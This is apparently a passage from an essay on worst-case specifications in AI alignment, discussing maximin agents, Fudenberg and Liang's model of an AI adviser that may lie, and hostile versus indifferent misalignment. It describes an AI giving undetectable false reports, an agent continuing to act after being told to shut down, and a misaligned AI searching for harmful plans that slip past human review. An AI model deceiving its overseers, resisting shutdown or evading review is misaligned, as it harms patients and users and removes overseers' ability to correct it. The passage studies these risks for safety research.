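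As in the earlier coin-toss examples, the guarantee holds only if the agent sticks to the policy it chose in advance. An agent that recalculates the worst case after seeing the signal prefers the compromise, as does one whose designer includes the signal in $O$. Yet the designer has good reason to put everything known about the world into $O$, because otherwise the agent might accept a large loss for one candidate in the real world in return for gains in worlds the designer knows aren't real. The more facts the designer includes, the less the agent can learn about values from what it sees later. The proposal has no clear solution to this conflict, and nobody can write down everything they know.

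Another difficulty with setting shutdown to 0 is that the agent has to predict what people would do without it, including whether they would later build a better AI, to know what each candidate would gain or lose. But this zero point also gives some protection against a mistaken candidate in the agent's set. Such a candidate might give the agent a reason to stop people from replacing it with an AI that lacked the mistake. Blocking the replacement would count as a loss for the values the replacement serves, provided those values are in the set, because the replacement is part of what happens after a shutdown.

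A designer who wants the agent to do more could add a small weight $\varepsilon$ on a best guess $u$, so that it maximises

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb E[u]+\min_{v\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[v].$$

This agent may accept small losses for some candidates to serve $u$. If it then learns that $u$ was wrong, it may not stop. An agent that had felled trees for timber might start replanting them to raise the value of the candidate it had harmed most, even though the people in charge wanted it to shut down. A smaller $\varepsilon$ limits the expected loss but doesn't make the agent obey.

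### Whether the conditions hold for values

Dennis's first condition plausibly holds here, because the designer doesn't know how to write down one accurate utility function, and a probability distribution over many is harder still. But the worst-case designer has to list the candidate utility functions, and there is no complete list of possible human values like the one the rules of chess gave for opponents. A list broad enough to be safe will probably include utility functions that conflict.

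The second condition is harder to meet. If the agent does nothing, its specification error is everything the best policy would have gained over shutting down. Maximin is therefore nearly optimal only when little is at stake beyond avoiding harm, or when some policy satisfies every candidate almost as well as a policy made for that candidate alone. Maximin might be nearly optimal for cleaning a floor, but not for reorganising an economy.

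A less demanding version limits how wrong the written utility function can be. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible plans, and an imaginary adversary may overstate their utilities by 100 points in total. An agent that picks the highest-rated plan can lose 100 points if the adversary puts the whole error on that plan. Picking at random from the 100 highest-rated plans limits the average loss from these errors to 1 point, but the agent gives up the difference between the top plan and the average of the top 100. The designer still has to estimate the total error to allow, and this may be no easier than writing a distribution over utility functions.

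### An adviser that may be lying

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who knows what they want but not whether an AI wants the same thing. In one example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment works and −1 if it fails, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. With no further information, the designer treats nobody and gets 0.

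The designer can let the AI use one more attribute of the patients, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. Only the AI knows how the attribute relates to the treatment. The AI reports a success rate for each group, and the designer treats every group whose reported rate is at least one half.

In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who benefit and the AI reports this, so the designer gets 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI lies and reports a success rate of zero in the 40% group and two-thirds in the 60% group. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate and the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the whole 60% group, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

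A less informative attribute limits the damage. Suppose the attribute singles out 19% of patients. To get the other 81% treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them benefit, which would put the overall success rate above 40%. The designer would notice, so the AI can affect treatment only for the 19%.

| What the AI may use | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
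| An attribute that singles out just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| An attribute that singles out 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

These three points and the lines joining them form the frontier, the set of all payoff pairs where the designer can't raise one column without lowering the other. Up to 20%, each gain in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount, and beyond 20%, by twice that amount.

A maximin designer tells the AI nothing. A designer who gives the worst case weight $\alpha$ and the best case weight $1-\alpha$ reveals the 40% attribute if $\alpha$ is below 1/3, the 20% attribute if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if it is above 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that $\alpha$ could be the probability that the AI is misaligned.

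On that reading, if the true probability of misalignment is 10%, revealing the 40% attribute earns 0.3 on average, so maximin has an error of 0.3. A designer who wrongly believed the probability was 25% would still make the right choice. If the true probability is 60%, maximin is optimal, but so is acting on any belief above one half. The worst-case specification has an advantage only if the designer can't tell even roughly how likely misalignment is, or can write only beliefs that put its probability much too low.

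Treating $\alpha$ as a probability works less well for the 20% attribute. The best case requires that everyone in the small group benefits, and the worst case requires that nobody does, so the two payoffs rest on different assumptions about the patients as well as about the AI. An aligned AI can't achieve a payoff of 0.2 if the people with the attribute don't benefit.

### Limiting what the AI can do

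In the revised *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026), the designer fixes the share of each group to treat, and the AI chooses which patients in the group to treat. The designer also chooses how informative the AI's inputs can be, by setting the lowest and highest possible success rates for patients with any given attribute.

Fixing the share of patients treated helps in the earlier example. If the AI must treat exactly 40% of patients, a hostile AI can still choose to treat only people who don't benefit, but it can't treat 60% of the population. The worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, while the best case stays at 0.4. But when the inputs are unrestricted, adjusting the share further only raises or lowers the best-case gain and the worst-case loss together, by the same amount.

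Restricting the inputs can improve this trade-off. Suppose the treatment works for 4/9 of a group, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted inputs, treating 4/9 of the group scores 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst, for a weighted score of −1/9, so treating nobody is better. Now suppose the designer finds inputs for which at least a third of the patients with any given attribute benefit, and treats only a sixth of the group. An aligned AI can still find patients who all benefit, which scores 1/6. At worst, a hostile AI chooses patients of whom only a third benefit, which scores −1/18. The weighted score is 1/36, so using the AI is now better than treating nobody.

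The best restrictions limit the AI's ability to identify one kind of patient more than another. If a treatment usually fails in some group, the designer should let the AI identify patients who clearly need it but limit its ability to identify those the treatment would clearly harm, since a hostile AI could use that ability to pick victims. The designer should do the reverse for a group in which the treatment usually works, because the AI is useful there for finding the few people who shouldn't have it.

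These restrictions work best where success and failure are about equally likely. Fudenberg and Liang consider three age groups with success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop relying on the AI first for the 1/10 group, then for the 7/10 group, and last for the 4/9 group. In the 1/10 group, nine in ten patients don't benefit even when the inputs are completely uninformative, so no restriction can make a hostile AI's choices much safer.

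A designer who puts all the weight on the worst case still never gives the AI any influence. The restrictions help only a designer who will accept some risk, and setting them requires knowing how informative an attribute could be before anyone knows what it predicts. The model assumes that the designer can find attributes with whatever limits they want.

### Hostile or merely indifferent

The revised *Friend or Foe* notes that a misaligned AI need not be malicious, only have a goal that differs from the designer's. Yet in the paper's model, a misaligned AI minimises the designer's payoff. Marklund and colleagues object to using this kind of worst case to measure the usual danger. People who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without intending to, and the animals would fare worse if people set out to torture them. Likewise, most alignment researchers worry about an AI that causes a catastrophe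 while pursuing some other goal.

They therefore place two reference points above the worst case. To the no-deployment comparison mentioned earlier, which they call the baseline value, they add the orthogonal value, which is what the designer can expect if events unfold without any connection to human preferences. To define it exactly, they take the distribution over sequences of events that has the shortest description and is independent of the true reward function. A performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

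$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset},$$

where $V^{\perp}$ is the orthogonal value and $V^{\emptyset}$ the baseline. The definition makes sense only if the baseline is higher. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline, so the damage counts as catastrophic only for a tiny $\eta$.

In the paper's toy grid, people have already moved the world close to the spot they want to reach and will keep moving it closer if left alone. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to people's wishes is equally likely to pass near the spot they want to reach or the one they want to avoid. An AI whose expected performance is 3.9 has undone half of what people could otherwise expect.

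Their Minecraft example shows why the worst case is even worse than a random outcome. In it, a player has spent a long time building a city and has a phobia of spiders. Replacing the world with randomly arranged blocks would destroy the city, but it almost certainly wouldn't produce buildings shaped like giant spiders. Only an AI that knew about the phobia and wanted to exploit it would build those.

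The distinction can change the designer's decision. In the earlier example, the treatment works for 40% of patients; suppose the AI must treat exactly 40% of them. An aligned AI scores 0.4 and a hostile one −0.4, so using the AI is worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below one half. An indifferent AI that picks patients without regard to need scores −0.08, because 40% of those it treats benefit and 60% don't. If indifference is the only kind of misalignment the designer needs to consider, using the AI is worthwhile until the chance of misalignment reaches five in six. A designer who instead assumes that a misaligned AI would be hostile will reject a useful AI when that chance is between one half and five in six.

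An indifferent AI won't necessarily choose at random, though. An AI trained to keep costs down might select the patients who are cheapest to treat. If those patients also need treatment least, the result could be nearly as bad as sabotage. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment, in which the AI's goal mixes the designer's payoff with something else, to future work.

### Whether anything is searching for the failure

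There are several reasons to be pessimistic about an AI, but only some of them support a worst-case specification. The strongest is that something is searching for the failure, as KataGo's adversary did. Suppose a million possible plans include 1,000 harmful ones that would pass human review, and better reviewing cuts that number to 10. If the AI picks plans without regard to the review, the risk falls from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. But if the AI is looking for a harmful plan that will pass, and is capable enough to find one, the better reviewing barely helps.

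The training process may produce a misaligned AI, but it isn't an adversary, so the danger depends on how common misaligned systems are among those it could produce. The designer should expect one if they are very common, but if they are rare, the possibility of getting one is a poor reason to assume the worst. Once trained, however, the AI may search for ways around its overseers. A designer can therefore estimate how likely training is to produce a misaligned system, and assume the worst about how any such system would behave.

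Researchers make other pessimistic assumptions for convenience. They may assume that they have no tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings, even if they think such tools could exist, because a method that works without the tools will also work with them. This approach fails if the pessimistic version of the problem has no solution, as in the earlier example of sorting photographs.

A researcher may also concentrate on bad scenarios because work on them makes the most difference. Suppose a project multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. It would raise a 50% chance to 60%, but a 99% chance only to about 99.3%. Someone who expects things to go well might therefore work on scenarios worse than the one they expect. This is a reason to spend research time on those scenarios, but it gives no reason to build an agent that assumes the worst.

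If reviewers would block the plan that best serves an AI's goal, the AI has a reason to search for failures in the review, even if it is indifferent to people. The designer might then assume the worst about the review without assuming that the AI wants to do as much harm as possible.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has an unrelated goal, in which case any plan that passes review causes a loss of 10. Otherwise the AI is aligned and provides a benefit of 0.5, for an expected benefit of 0.45. Past experience with honest mistakes suggests that the review catches 99% of harmful plans. The designer therefore calculates an expected loss of 0.01 and deploys the AI. But if a misaligned AI gets past the review 80% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8, and deployment has an expected net loss of 0.35. A designer who assumed that the review would always fail would have kept the AI switched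 off and lost nothing.

Both of Dennis's conditions hold in this example if 99% is the only figure the designer can specify. A designer who guessed that the review would catch such an AI half the time would also have kept it switched off. But if the review actually catches it more than 55% of the time, deployment is the better choice, and assuming the worst leads the designer to the wrong decision.
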